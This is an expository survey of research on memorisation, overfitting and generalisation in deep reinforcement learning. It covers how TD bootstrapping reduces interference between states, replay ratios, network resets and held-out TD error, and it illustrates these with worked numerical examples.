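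To find the cause of the problem, Preston Fu and colleagues trained a second, "passive" network to fit the main network's targets without influencing them. Passive networks of every size had higher held-out error when the targets came from a narrow main network, while even small ones did fairly well with targets from a wide one. They concluded that the cause was poor targets from networks with too little capacity, and said explicitly that it was not memorisation of the training values. Their result suggests that a rise in held-out error may not always be a case of the private-weight problem.

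### How well a memoriser can score

The choice of success measure can hide memorisation, even on new states. Suppose an action is worth 1 in the 256 states that match the ten-bit pattern 1#0####### and 0 in the other 768. A pure memoriser has stored 100 of the 1,024 states, 25 of which match the pattern. It returns the right value for each stored state and 0 for every other state.

The memoriser gets all 100 stored states right. Of the 924 states it has never seen, it is right about the 693 that don't match the pattern and wrong about the 231 that do, so it scores exactly 75% on new states. A program that always answered 0 would get the same score on those states. The score would be higher for a narrower pattern. If five positions were fixed instead of two, only 32 states would match, and always answering 0 would be right 97% of the time.

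If we score the matching states separately, the memoriser gets none of the 231 right, whereas an agent that had learned the pattern would get them all. A network would usually fall in between. For example, in the shared-and-private model with c² = 100s², a network trained on the 25 matching states would give a new matching state a value of 0.2. The matching states also matter most to the agent, because they are the only ones in which the action is worth taking.

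### The trade-off between bias and overfitting

A learner that ignored the eight irrelevant bits from the start would have only four groups to learn, but it might also ignore something it needs. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) analyse this trade-off for an agent that learns from a fixed set of stored data and cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent has only its history of observations, actions and rewards, and a mapping φ sorts such histories into groups.

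They split the reward the agent loses, compared with an optimal policy, into two parts. The asymptotic bias is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because φ has discarded something useful. Overfitting is the additional loss from limited data. They prove an upper bound for each.

For the bias, let ε be the largest difference between what the full history implies about the hidden state and what the group alone implies, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If R_max is the largest possible reward, then

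bias ≤ 2ε·R_max / (1 − γ)³

For overfitting, let K be the number of groups and A the number of actions, and suppose the data contain n transitions for every pair of group and action. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

overfitting ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √[(1/2n) · ln(2K·A^(1+K) / δ)]

The logarithm grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of groups, so the overfitting bound is roughly proportional to √(K/n). Merging groups lowers this bound but may raise the bound on bias.

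In the ten-bit task, with two actions and δ = 0.05, the overfitting bound for 1,024 separate states is about 9 times the bound for four groups if n is the same. But if the total amount of data is the same, each separate state gets 1/256 as many transitions as each group, and the bound is nearly 150 times as high. François-Lavet and colleagues describe both bounds as loose, so the calculation indicates the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to actual losses.

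The bias bound handles wildcards poorly because it measures lost information about the entire hidden state. Discarding a bit that has no effect on rewards or transitions can make ε large even though the agent loses nothing useful. François-Lavet and colleagues mention bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states behave, as a way to account for this.

Neither bound includes the number of training passes. The analysis assumes that the agent finds the best policy for a model built by counting its stored transitions. The overfitting term therefore measures the error that can remain even after the agent has made full use of its data.

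François-Lavet and colleagues tested the trade-off on 50 randomly generated tasks, each with five hidden states, five possible observations and two actions. Agents chose actions using the latest one, two or three observations and the actions between them, which gives 5, 50 or 500 possible histories. With only a few recorded trajectories, the agents using the shortest history did best. With more data, the agents using longer histories did better. Deep Q-learning overfitted less than the method based on counting, but with little data it also did worse with the longer histories than with the short one.

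Their other experiment comes closer to separating evidence from repetition. A deep Q-network controlled a simulated house with solar panels, a battery and hydrogen storage, using electricity-production data from a real home in Belgium. François-Lavet and colleagues reduced the variety of the training data by dividing each season into blocks and copying one block over the others. The network still trained on about a year of data, but at the most extreme setting only a sixteenth of it was distinct. They then tested the policies on a different year. Agents that saw the last 12 hours of production and consumption did better than agents that saw only 3 hours when the training data had its full variety, but worse when much of the year consisted of copies.

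## Why learning from one's own predictions weakens generalisation between states

In the shared-and-private-weight model, two fixed scales determined how much an update on one state changed the estimates for others. A deep network learns its own features, so this effect can grow or shrink during training. Several experiments suggest that TD learning tends to shrink it, making the network behave more like a lookup table, and that bootstrapping is part of the reason.

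### How one state's update reaches another

Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s under some policy. Its gradient, ∇V(s), is a list with one number per weight, giving the amount by which V(s) changes per unit change in that weight. Suppose the estimate for state x is above its target by δ_x, which is negative if the estimate is too low. A gradient step with learning rate α then changes the estimate for another state y by approximately

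change in V(y) = −α · δ_x · (∇V(x) · ∇V(y))

The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. This inner product is the interference between x and y.

Suppose a linear model has one weight for each of three bits. The gradients for states 100 and 110 are (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), so their inner product is 1. The inner product of 100's gradient with itself is also 1, so an update on 100 moves the estimates for both states equally. A table instead has eight weights, one per state. Each state's gradient has a single 1 in a different place, so the inner product for any two different states is 0. Training on 100 therefore leaves the estimate for 110 at its starting value, and the same is true of a network whose states have zero interference, however many weights it has.

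Interference can also increase error. If the estimate for one state is too low and the estimate for a similar state is too high, correcting the first makes the second worse. If both are too low, an update on either one improves both. An update on x reduces the squared error at y only if the product δ_x · δ_y · (∇V(x) · ∇V(y)) is positive.

### Interference and the generalisation gap

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) compared TD learning with ordinary classification on the same two sets of photographs, one of house numbers and one of everyday objects, each with ten classes. The classifiers saw whole images. The TD agents started with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre and could either move it in four directions to reveal more or guess the class. An episode ended with a correct guess or after 20 steps. The researchers used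 each image as the random seed for one starting state, so they could train agents on one set of seeds and test them on another. They varied the size of the networks and trained them on between 20 and 50,000 images.

Among TD agents with the same, sufficiently large number of training images, those with less interference tended to have a larger generalisation gap. Among classifiers the relationship was reversed, possibly because a classifier has to change its outputs in opposite directions for images of different classes. Low interference between those images may therefore mean that it has learned to tell the classes apart.

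The evidence is weaker when all the training-set sizes are pooled. The correlation was then above 0.9 for classification, but for TD it was negative and too weak to show a clear trend. Two regression tasks without bootstrapping also had weak negative correlations. The number of training images alone explained most of the gap. This experiment therefore links low interference to memorisation in TD learning, but it does not establish that bootstrapping causes either.

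Bengio and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in their Atari experiments. They trained new networks on recorded play from a trained agent in three games. After an update on one transition, they measured how much the TD loss fell on transitions up to 30 steps before or after it. Some networks had fixed targets, which were the actual discounted returns, the trained agent's Q-values, or the reward plus the trained agent's value for the next state. Updates towards these targets generally reduced the loss on nearby transitions too, especially within ten steps. With Q-learning, where the targets came from the learner's own estimates, this reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. With two of the optimisers, Q-learning updates slightly increased the loss on nearby transitions.

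The last of the fixed targets uses the same formula as Q-learning, only with estimates from a finished network. The formula is therefore not enough to explain the difference, and the learner's own changing estimates are the likelier cause. (The measured benefit also depends on the size of the errors, so it does not follow that the gradients themselves were ten times less aligned.)

If bootstrapping is responsible, relying on it less should help. TD(λ) makes this possible by averaging targets that look different numbers of steps ahead. An n-step target adds up n actual rewards before using the estimate for the state reached, and TD(λ) gives it the weight

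(1 − λ) · λ^(n−1)

At λ = 0, learning uses only the one-step target. As λ approaches 1, the target approaches the actual return, the target in Monte Carlo learning. At λ = 0.9, the target uses ten rewards on average before it bootstraps. On Ms. Pac-Man, Bengio and colleagues found that the closer λ was to 1, the more alike the gradients of neighbouring states became. Updates also benefited neighbouring states more than they did under Q-learning.

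They suggest that errors with opposite signs cause the problem. Suppose six consecutive states have estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, there are no rewards, and γ = 1. Every estimate except the last is 1 below its target, so an update that raises them all moves each of them towards its target. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are the same size but alternate in sign, and an update that raises all the estimates moves about half of them away from their targets. In the shared-and-private model, such errors cancel in the shared weight, so only the private weights can fit them.

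Partly trained networks produce inconsistent estimates, and bootstrapping uses these as training targets. Among networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man, those with both high interference and frequent sign changes between neighbouring states scored much worse. However, Bengio and colleagues say a full explanation of the mechanism remains elusive.

### Why TD learning fits differences before averages

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation. The paper starts with a table of values and a fixed policy, where interference plays no role, and analyses the order in which TD learning gets different parts of the value function right.

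Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, A and B. Leaving A gives a reward of 1 and leaving B gives 0. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 5.26 and B 4.74, so their average is 5 and the difference is small. Both estimates start at zero, and the learner updates them together ten times with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Monte Carlo estimate after ten updates | 3.43 | 3.09 |
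| TD estimate after ten updates | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The Monte Carlo estimates are too low, but their ratio is correct. The TD estimates make A look nearly three times as valuable as B. TD has already learned most of the difference between the states, because that difference appears directly in the rewards. It has learned less than a tenth of their average value, which must build up through repeated bootstrapping.

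With more states, eigenvectors of the transition matrix take the place of the average and the difference. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values across states that keeps its shape when we replace each state's value with the expected value of the next state. Only its size changes, by a factor μ called the eigenvalue. A pattern with the same value everywhere has μ = 1, and one that flips sign at every step has μ = −1. After training time t, the remaining fraction of the error along each pattern is

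Monte Carlo: exp(−t)
TD: exp(−t(1 − γμ))

Monte Carlo learning corrects every pattern at the same rate. In the two-state example, TD corrects the alternating pattern 19 times faster than the constant one, at rates of 1.9 and 0.1. Lyle and colleagues call a pattern smooth if values change little from one state to the next, and they found that TD fits the non-smooth parts first.

The TD loss has the same bias. An error along a pattern contributes to the squared TD error in proportion to (1 − γμ)². This factor is 3.61 for the alternating pattern and 0.01 for the constant one, so an error in the difference adds 361 times as much to the loss as an equally large error in the overall level. Minimising TD loss therefore strongly favours getting local differences right, even while the overall level is far off.

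Generalisation can be modelled with a kernel K(x,y), a fixed function that determines how far an update on x moves the estimate for y. Most useful kernels give similar states similar values, so they extend smooth patterns well to unvisited states. But TD targets contain these patterns only late in training. Lyle and colleagues illustrated the problem with random walks on randomly generated graphs and a kernel made from the 20 smoothest patterns. Adding training states improved predictions for the other states when the targets contained the whole value function, but not when they contained only the 20 least smooth patterns.

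The last part of the argument concerns networks whose features change. A standard approximation shows that gradient descent, because it takes steps of finite size, also nudges the weights towards regions where the gradient of the loss is small. Early TD targets vary sharply between neighbouring states. If those states share weights, fitting one disturbs the others and produces new errors. Lyle and colleagues argue that the network can best fit these targets while keeping gradients small by reducing this interference between states. They derive the nudge towards small gradients mathematically, but its effect on interference is an interpretation. They acknowledge that one term in their formula might seem to favour the opposite outcome, because it encourages the gradients of successive states to align.

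A small experiment supports the idea that early targets have a lasting effect on a network. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly varying functions, then retrained them on the true value function of Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The retrained networks interpolated badly between the training states.

The argument also requires that smoothness over time and smoothness over appearance usually coincide. Lyle and colleagues note that they can differ, as when a video game character walks through a door and the whole screen changes in one step.

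### Trained networks that generalise less than untrained ones

To test the theory, Lyle and colleagues introduced a measure called the update rank. They took a sample of stored transitions, made one training step on each separately, and recorded how much each step changed the estimates for all the sampled states. These changes form a matrix with one row per training step. For a table, only the diagonal is non-zero and the rank equals the number of states. For a value function with a single weight, every step changes the estimates in the same pattern and the rank is 1. A high rank therefore suggests memorisation. (They ignored directions of change less than a tenth as strong as the strongest.)

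The update rank of DQN agents on Atari games started low but had risen markedly after five million frames. In games with frequent rewards, the trained networks generalised less between states than networks with random weights did. Without rewards, the rank stayed low, as the theory predicts for targets with no sharp variation. The comparison with random weights shows only that training reduced generalisation between states. An untrained network's low rank doesn't make it a good model, because its updates spread widely whether or not the states are related.

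Lyle and colleagues also studied actor-critic agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. When the actor and critic were separate networks, the critic had a higher update rank than the actor early in training in every game tested, though in some games the actor later overtook it. The comparison is inexact because they recorded signed changes in value for critics but only the size of the change in action probabilities for actors.

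### Values may need details that actions do not

Even without bootstrapping, value networks might memorise more because states that look alike can have different values. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) describe two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent runs to the right and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The opening screens have the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the best action in both is to move right. But a typical agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With γ = 0.99, the opening screens would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

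No task-relevant feature on the screen shows how long the level is. The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background, so a network can get both values right by using the colour, a spurious feature that will mislead it on new levels. The two screens have the same best action but different values, so a value function that fits the training levels exactly has to use the background, which a policy can ignore. Monte Carlo targets would also push the network to use the colour, since the actual returns differ.

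Raileanu and Fergus trained agents with PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels. With more levels, the agents did better on new ones but fitted their value targets less accurately. The number of levels could have caused both changes, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that accurate values do harm. They tested this more directly with their own algorithm, DAAC, which keeps the value function in a separate network. Its policy network learns to predict the advantage instead, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The advantage depends less on how many steps remain than the value does. On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC scored 131 on training levels and 162 on new ones. A rival algorithm, PPG, scored higher on training levels (145) but lower on new ones (152).

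Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) later confirmed part of this account in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated how much a network's features reveal about which training level the agent is in. Compared with a shared network's features, a separate critic's held 35% more of this information and a separate actor's held 20% less. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights, so the benefit of separation did not come only from having more weights. Predicting the advantage made no noticeable difference to performance in their tests, whereas Raileanu and Fergus had found that it helped.

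Garcin and colleagues also examined the extra training phase in which PPG trains the actor's network to predict values. The extra gradient updates were the main reason the network held more information about individual levels. Performance improved only when those updates used large and diverse batches. This fits the distinction between doing more updates and having more evidence, although neither PPG nor PPO relies on a long-lived replay buffer.

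A Q-learning agent has no separate actor, so any level-specific detail in its value estimates can affect what it does.

### The case for less generalisation

In *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020) argue that many TD learners have too much interference, although so far it has looked like something a learner should preserve. In Mountain Car, two states with almost the same position and velocity can have quite different values, because the slightly faster car reaches the top and the slower one must roll back and try again. A network that receives position and velocity as raw numbers tends to give both states similar values.

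Ghiassian and colleagues changed only the input. One method divided position and velocity into 20 intervals each and gave the network 40 binary inputs, of which exactly two were 1. The other, tile coding, laid eight overlapping grids over the state space and marked the cell containing the current state in each. They tested both methods with five learning systems, from a plain network to one with replay, an adaptive optimiser and a target network. The tasks were estimating values in Mountain Car, controlling the car, and swinging up a two-jointed robot called Acrobot.

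In most cases, the networks with the new inputs learned faster and performed at least as well by the end. They also worked with a wider range of learning rates. Ghiassian and colleagues could measure interference in the value-estimation task, and the new inputs reduced it there. They did not test the agents on different environments, and both tasks are small, one with two input variables and the other with four.

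With the new inputs, the network can still generalise between states, which a table cannot do. Two states with the same position but different velocities share an active input, so the network can learn something about that position at any velocity, much as a wildcard pattern would. The encoding weakens the automatic sharing between states whose numbers are close. The results are therefore evidence against indiscriminate generalisation, but not against sharing that follows the structure of the task.

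Sharing updates indiscriminately between states is particularly risky with bootstrapping, because the next state usually resembles the current one. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the resulting loop. A reward raises Q(s,a), and because the next state s' looks similar, Q(s',a) rises too. This makes a more likely to be the highest-valued action in s', which raises the next target for Q(s,a), and the cycle can repeat. In the experiments, the highest-valued action in the next state matched the previous action far more often than usual. With a table, updating the estimate for s does not change the estimate for s', so the update cannot immediately raise its own target unless s' is the same state as s.

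Sharing also weakens one advantage of bootstrapping. According to *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026), bootstrapping can reduce noise by combining the estimates of diverse next states if these estimates depend only weakly on one another. When one update moves them all together, their errors are less likely to cancel.

### Speed on visited states and transfer to new ones

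The two sides mostly measure different things, and an agent can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Ghiassian and colleagues measured how quickly an agent learned a task when it was trained and tested under the same conditions. Bengio and colleagues, like Raileanu and Fergus, tested agents on images or levels outside the training set.

A small numerical experiment by Lyle and colleagues shows both effects in one task. Fifty states form a circle, the agent always moves to the next one, and only state 25 gives a reward. The learner updates the values of the first 40 states and is tested on the other ten. With a narrow kernel, which shares almost nothing between states, it fitted the training states easily but predicted zero for the other ten. With a wide kernel and γ = 0.99, its TD estimates diverged. Monte Carlo learning with the same wide kernel stayed stable and predicted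 the ten unseen states better, although it blurred the sharp drop in value just after the reward. Sharing broadly between states was therefore harmful mainly when combined with bootstrapping.

This suggests learning in two stages. One network first learns good values or actions by TD, with little generalisation between states. A new network is then trained to copy the first network's outputs, which is called distillation. The new network's targets are fixed and already contain the smooth parts of the value function, so it never has to fit the sharply varying early targets.

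Lyle and colleagues first tried this with DQN agents on four Atari games. Some students copied the teacher's Q-values for all actions, and others copied only its choice of action. Both kinds changed their action less often than the teacher when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens. The students that copied only actions were the most resistant to noise, and in three of the four games they matched or nearly matched the teacher's score.

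Students that copied Q-values still had to represent values, so their improvement suggests a problem with TD training. Students that copied actions improved further, which fits Raileanu and Fergus's argument that representing values takes more detail than choosing actions. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. In a related comparison, students that copied advantages had a much lower update rank than those that copied Q-values.

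Noise and blended screens are a limited test of generalisation, so Lyle and colleagues also distilled PPO policies on Procgen and tested the students on new levels. The students' generalisation gap was no larger than the teachers', and in five games they scored significantly higher than the teachers on the new levels. The training levels therefore contained enough information to learn a better policy than the teachers had learned. Lyle and colleagues did not report testing distilled Q-values on new levels, so the case for distilling a replay-trained Q-function depends on the Atari results.

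### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work complicates the claim that bootstrapping harms generalisation. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares TD with Monte Carlo learning. Stitching means combining parts of separate experiences into a solution that the agent has never seen as a whole. TD can do this naturally, since value can pass from one recorded route to another where they meet.

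Their agents moved boxes to target squares on a grid. In one test, they practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a TD version of DQN was almost perfect on the new task, while two Monte Carlo methods had large generalisation gaps. With four boxes, however, the TD version's success rate on the new task fell to zero. Efficient solutions often passed through arrangements of boxes that had never occurred in training.

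In another test, the agents practised placing two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to place all three. Most of the methods, both TD and Monte Carlo, had fairly small gaps. Using a larger critic network narrowed the gap by more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo did. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Bengio and colleagues that larger networks have less interference under TD. It suggests that low interference alone does not reliably predict success on new tasks.

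Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar states and goals, which is different from testing whether an agent can recognise an irrelevant detail in an unfamiliar state. They also collected 500 million transitions for 5 million updates, or a hundred new transitions per update, so there was little risk of memorising a small buffer.

Recent theory also shows that value estimates can be useful training targets while they are still being learned. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer on a specially constructed family of tasks, where the features that predict value are hidden quadratic functions of the input, such as products of two coordinates. The paper proves that, if the target carries a strong enough signal, a single TD update makes the hidden layer respond more to those features.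 Updating the whole network also reduces prediction error more than updating the output layer alone. An imperfect estimate for a later stage can even be used to train the network for an earlier stage that has no rewards.

Bootstrapping therefore does not always prevent a network from learning the right features. Whether it does in practice may depend on how much the learner bootstraps, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes the efficiency of different degrees of bootstrapping as a key open question. The proof by Li and colleagues also depends on conditions that a replay buffer does not provide. Their agent explores at random, collects a new batch of episodes for every update, and never reuses an old batch.

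## What experiments show when stored data is reused more often

To test whether heavy reuse makes an agent memorise, researchers need to measure the error in its value estimates for states outside the stored data. In most environments they cannot measure this exactly because they don't know the correct values. In 2019 Justin Fu and colleagues therefore used eight tasks small enough for a computer to solve exactly, including several grid worlds, a simplified Mountain Car and a randomly connected graph.

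### Overfitting in tasks with exact solutions

Their version of Q-learning alternates between computing targets from the current Q-function and training a network to fit those targets while they stay fixed. To measure overfitting, they recorded the sequence of Q-functions from one normal run and fitted networks to the resulting targets again, using different amounts of data. They calculated the exact expected TD error over all the states the current policy would visit and all possible next states. Every network had the same sequence of targets, so a badly fitted network could not make its fit worse by collecting poor data.

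Networks trained on fewer samples had a higher error on this measure. Sampling from a replay buffer gave the lowest error, even though the buffer held data from older policies and the measure used the states that the current policy visits. Justin Fu and colleagues think replay works mainly because it reduces overfitting and covers the state space well. Coverage also seems to matter by itself. In another test, the networks trained on every state, and only the weight given to each state varied. Weighting all states equally, or as a replay buffer would, still gave some of the highest returns.

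Larger networks also earned higher returns despite the overfitting, because too little capacity did more harm than overfitting. With bootstrapping, a network has to represent both the final Q-function and every intermediate one on the way to it, and small networks often failed to do so.

The number of updates had a different effect from the amount of data. When the agent collected 32 new samples per round, a moderate number of gradient steps per sample gave the best returns. Too few steps slowed learning, while too many could speed it up at first but then cause overfitting. Using an oracle with access to the exact error or the returns to decide when to stop each round gave a modest gain.

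Replay can reduce overfitting or cause it. A large, varied buffer gives the network more distinct states to fit, while many updates on a small buffer let it fit those few states too closely. Changing the replay ratio therefore tests something different from changing the buffer size, although both can be described as "more replay".

The sample-size experiment measured overfitting directly, but its error combines two failures. A network may fit the random next states in the sample, or it may fail to generalise its value estimates to states missing from the sample. Only the second failure is memorisation of whole states. The evidence on gradient steps is less direct because it consists mostly of returns.

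### Too much training on early data

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied whether overfitting to early experience (the primacy bias) can damage later learning.

In their most extreme test, called heavy priming, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which makes one update per step by default. The agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then went back to one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. Each of the first 100 transitions had contributed the equivalent of 1,000 full updates, compared with 20 for a transition that passes through a full buffer at a replay ratio of 20. They acknowledge that no practical agent would train this way.

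In their second, more realistic test, SAC performed poorly on the same task with nine updates per step. To check whether the agent had failed because it collected bad data, the researchers gave its buffer to a new agent with fresh networks. The new agent's returns rose quickly towards the best achievable level, which showed that the data was good enough.

DrQ, an agent that learns from images, showed a similar pattern. In one run it made no progress on swinging up a pole, even though about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal and received the reward.

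These tests locate the fault in the networks' weights but do not show what was wrong with them. The weights may have encoded details of the early states, or the network may have become less able to learn anything new (loss of plasticity). Besides new weights, the fresh agent had the advantage of a large buffer for its first updates, instead of a nearly empty one. Nikishin and colleagues inferred overfitting from the returns and did not test the value estimates on held-out states.

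### Resetting the network and keeping the data

The fresh-network experiment suggests a simple remedy. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave some or all of an agent's layers new random weights while keeping its replay buffer. They reset SAC's networks completely every 200,000 steps. The table gives the average score of the middle half of runs on ten simulated control tasks.

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
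|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

The agents had the same amount of experience in every row. Without resets, their performance fell steadily as the number of updates rose. With resets, they did best at a ratio of 32 and still performed reasonably at 256. At a ratio of 1, resets may have hurt performance somewhat, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

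Resets may help partly because they let a network start training with more data. SAC's buffer kept every transition, so networks reset at step 800,000 began training on 800,000 transitions. They skipped the early stage in which a high replay ratio means thousands of updates on a few states. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Restoring the original random weights worked as well as drawing new ones, so unlucky starting weights did not cause the problem. Resetting only the critic usually had more effect than resetting only the actor.

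Resets also helped when each algorithm used its best settings. DrQ's score rose from 569 to 762, and on Atari 100K the SPR agent's score rose from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance. But the gains varied by task. A simulated cheetah learned to run reliably without resets and gained little from them, while a hopping robot and a humanoid improved.

Resets made no difference to SPR with 3-step targets but improved its score by up to 40% with 20-step targets. This is consistent with the idea that the networks were fitting noise, because longer targets vary more from one sample to the next and so give a network more noise to fit.

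Ordinary remedies for overfitting did not work. The researchers tried an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. SAC scored 501 without either, 412 with the penalty and 219 with dropout. None of eleven penalty strengths enabled the heavily primed agent to recover. If overfitting had been the only problem, at least one of these methods should probably have helped.

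D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, used resets to train agents with about ten times the usual number of updates, which significantly improved their scores on Atari 100K and simulated control tasks. They argue that updates gradually reduce a network's ability to learn and generalise, so a high replay ratio exhausts this ability before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore reset more often at higher ratios. Their version of SAC ran at a ratio of 32 with complete resets, according to *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024). Their Atari agent, SR-SPR, ran at ratios up to 16. It reset its later layers completely but moved the convolutional layers only 20% of the way towards random weights, which preserved much of what they had learned about images.

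BBF, the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues ran at a ratio of 8, builds on SR-SPR. Each reset moves its convolutional layers 50% of the way to new random weights. It schedules resets by gradient steps instead of game steps, and one every 40,000 gradient steps means one every 5,000 game steps at a ratio of 8 or every 20,000 at a ratio of 2. BBF also has a much larger network. Widening SR-SPR's network beyond about twice its normal width did not improve its scores, but BBF's scores kept improving up to four times the normal width.

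Weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty, improved BBF, and the benefit grew with the replay ratio. The L2 penalty failed in the earlier experiments, but those agents used it instead of resets, while BBF combined weight decay with resets and a large network. The higher scores are consistent with the overfitting that Schwarzer and colleagues expected, but they do not show that the network had memorised states, because resets and weight decay can also help for other reasons.

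### Error on held-out transitions

A more direct check is to keep some transitions out of training and measure the TD error on them. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, use this validation TD error to diagnose and correct inefficient agents. They recommend reducing it with any regularisation method from supervised learning. They also tested a simple method that chooses between regularisation methods during training based on validation error, and it worked across several sets of control tasks.

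Unlike returns, validation TD error shows whether a network's fit extends beyond the exact transitions it trained on. But a low validation error does not rule out memorisation. In a task where rewards are very rare, a network that outputs zero everywhere has almost no TD error on either the training or the held-out transitions. If the held-out transitions come from the same episodes as the training data, both sets may also contain the same spurious features. A network that relies on a cloud in the background can then do well on a held-out frame recorded a moment after a stored one, but fail on a new level without the cloud. A high validation error can also have causes other than memorisation.

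### How moving targets raise held-out error

The most detailed study of those other causes (Preston Fu and colleagues, 2025) used networks 256 to 4,096 units wide, batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions and replay ratios from 1 to 8. Larger batches can increase held-out error in narrow networks, an effect the researchers call TD-overfitting.

This can happen without memorisation. Suppose a stored transition has a target of 10 and an estimate of 6. An update raises the estimate to 8, which reduces the error from 4 to 2. A narrow network has to use the same features for many states, so the update might also raise the estimate for an unrelated state u from 5 to 7.

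Suppose a held-out transition leads from state y to u without a reward. With γ = 0.9 and estimates of 4.5 for y and 5 for u, the transition's error was zero. When the target network copies the new weights, which raise the estimate for u to 7, the target for y becomes 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If the estimate for y has not changed, the error is now 1.8. The training error has fallen and the held-out error has risen, even though the network has not memorised individual states. In a wider network that keeps the states more separate, the same update might raise the estimate for u by only 0.2, and the held-out error would be 0.18.

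Larger batches can make this worse because they average out more of the noise in the gradient, so each update moves the network more directly towards its current targets. This helps when the targets are good but can do harm when they are poor, as they were for narrow networks in the passive-network experiment. In the crawling task, larger batches stopped helping or did harm at widths of 256 and 512, while wider networks could use them without harm.

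Preston Fu and colleagues found no clear sign of classical overfitting as the networks grew. They attribute this to the training targets in TD learning, which keep changing and so are rarely fitted completely. The shared-and-private-weight model instead assumed fixed targets and an exact fit.

One of the 2019 results supports their account. Justin Fu and colleagues found that slowing the movement of the targets mostly delayed learning, but slightly improved the final returns of the two smallest networks. Moving targets therefore seem to be a problem mainly for networks with little capacity.

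The 2025 study also found that a higher replay ratio lowers the largest batch an agent can use before held-out error begins to rise. If σ is the replay ratio and M the size of the network, a rough formula for this limit is

largest useful batch ≈ a / [σ^p · (1 + b/M^q)]

where a, b, p and q are positive constants fitted to each task. A larger network raises the limit, but only up to a/σ^p, after which the replay ratio is the main constraint. If p were exactly 1, this upper limit would keep the product of ratio and batch size constant, and with it the average number of times the learner draws each transition.

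At a ratio of 8, the best batch size differed by a factor of about 40 between network sizes. Agents with batches two to four times too large needed only about 18% more data to reach the same performance, but those with batches 8 to 16 times too small needed about 52% more.

With suitable batch sizes, raising the replay ratio generally reduced the amount of data an agent needed over the range tested, and so did enlarging its network. Splitting extra computing power between the two worked best. Agents needed 26% more data on average when all of it went into the replay ratio, and 11% more when all of it went into network size.

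This study measured generalisation to held-out transitions and attributed the failure to something other than memorisation. However, its agents controlled simulated robots using measurements such as joint positions, which contain far fewer irrelevant details than images do. They also made at most 8 updates per step, while the clearest damage in Nikishin and colleagues' table occurred at 32 and above. The study therefore gives a well-supported alternative to memorisation for narrow networks, but it does not rule out memorisation in image-based agents or at much higher update ratios.

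### Why no replay ratio is best for every agent

The same replay ratio can suit one algorithm and harm another. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions, using one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. The older Double DQN algorithm gets part of this benefit from a single Q-function and its target network.

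Double DQN normally has a replay ratio of 1/4, but the new algorithm ran at 1/8, updating both Q-functions together every eight steps. It scored 31% higher than Double DQN over 57 Atari games. Doubling the new algorithm's ratio to 1/4 lowered its performance on a set of 11 games. To test whether a lower ratio was better in general, the researchers also ran Double DQN at 1/8 on all 57 games and found no benefit.

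Nagarajan and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible reason for the harm, since a higher ratio makes the learner sample each transition more often. Another is that every update can change the agent's behaviour, so more updates fill the buffer with data from more policies. Repetition alone does not easily explain the results, because a variant with two entirely separate networks also did worse at the higher ratio of 1/4, where each network received only as many updates as Double DQN's single network normally does. Double DQN, by contrast, gained nothing from a lower ratio.

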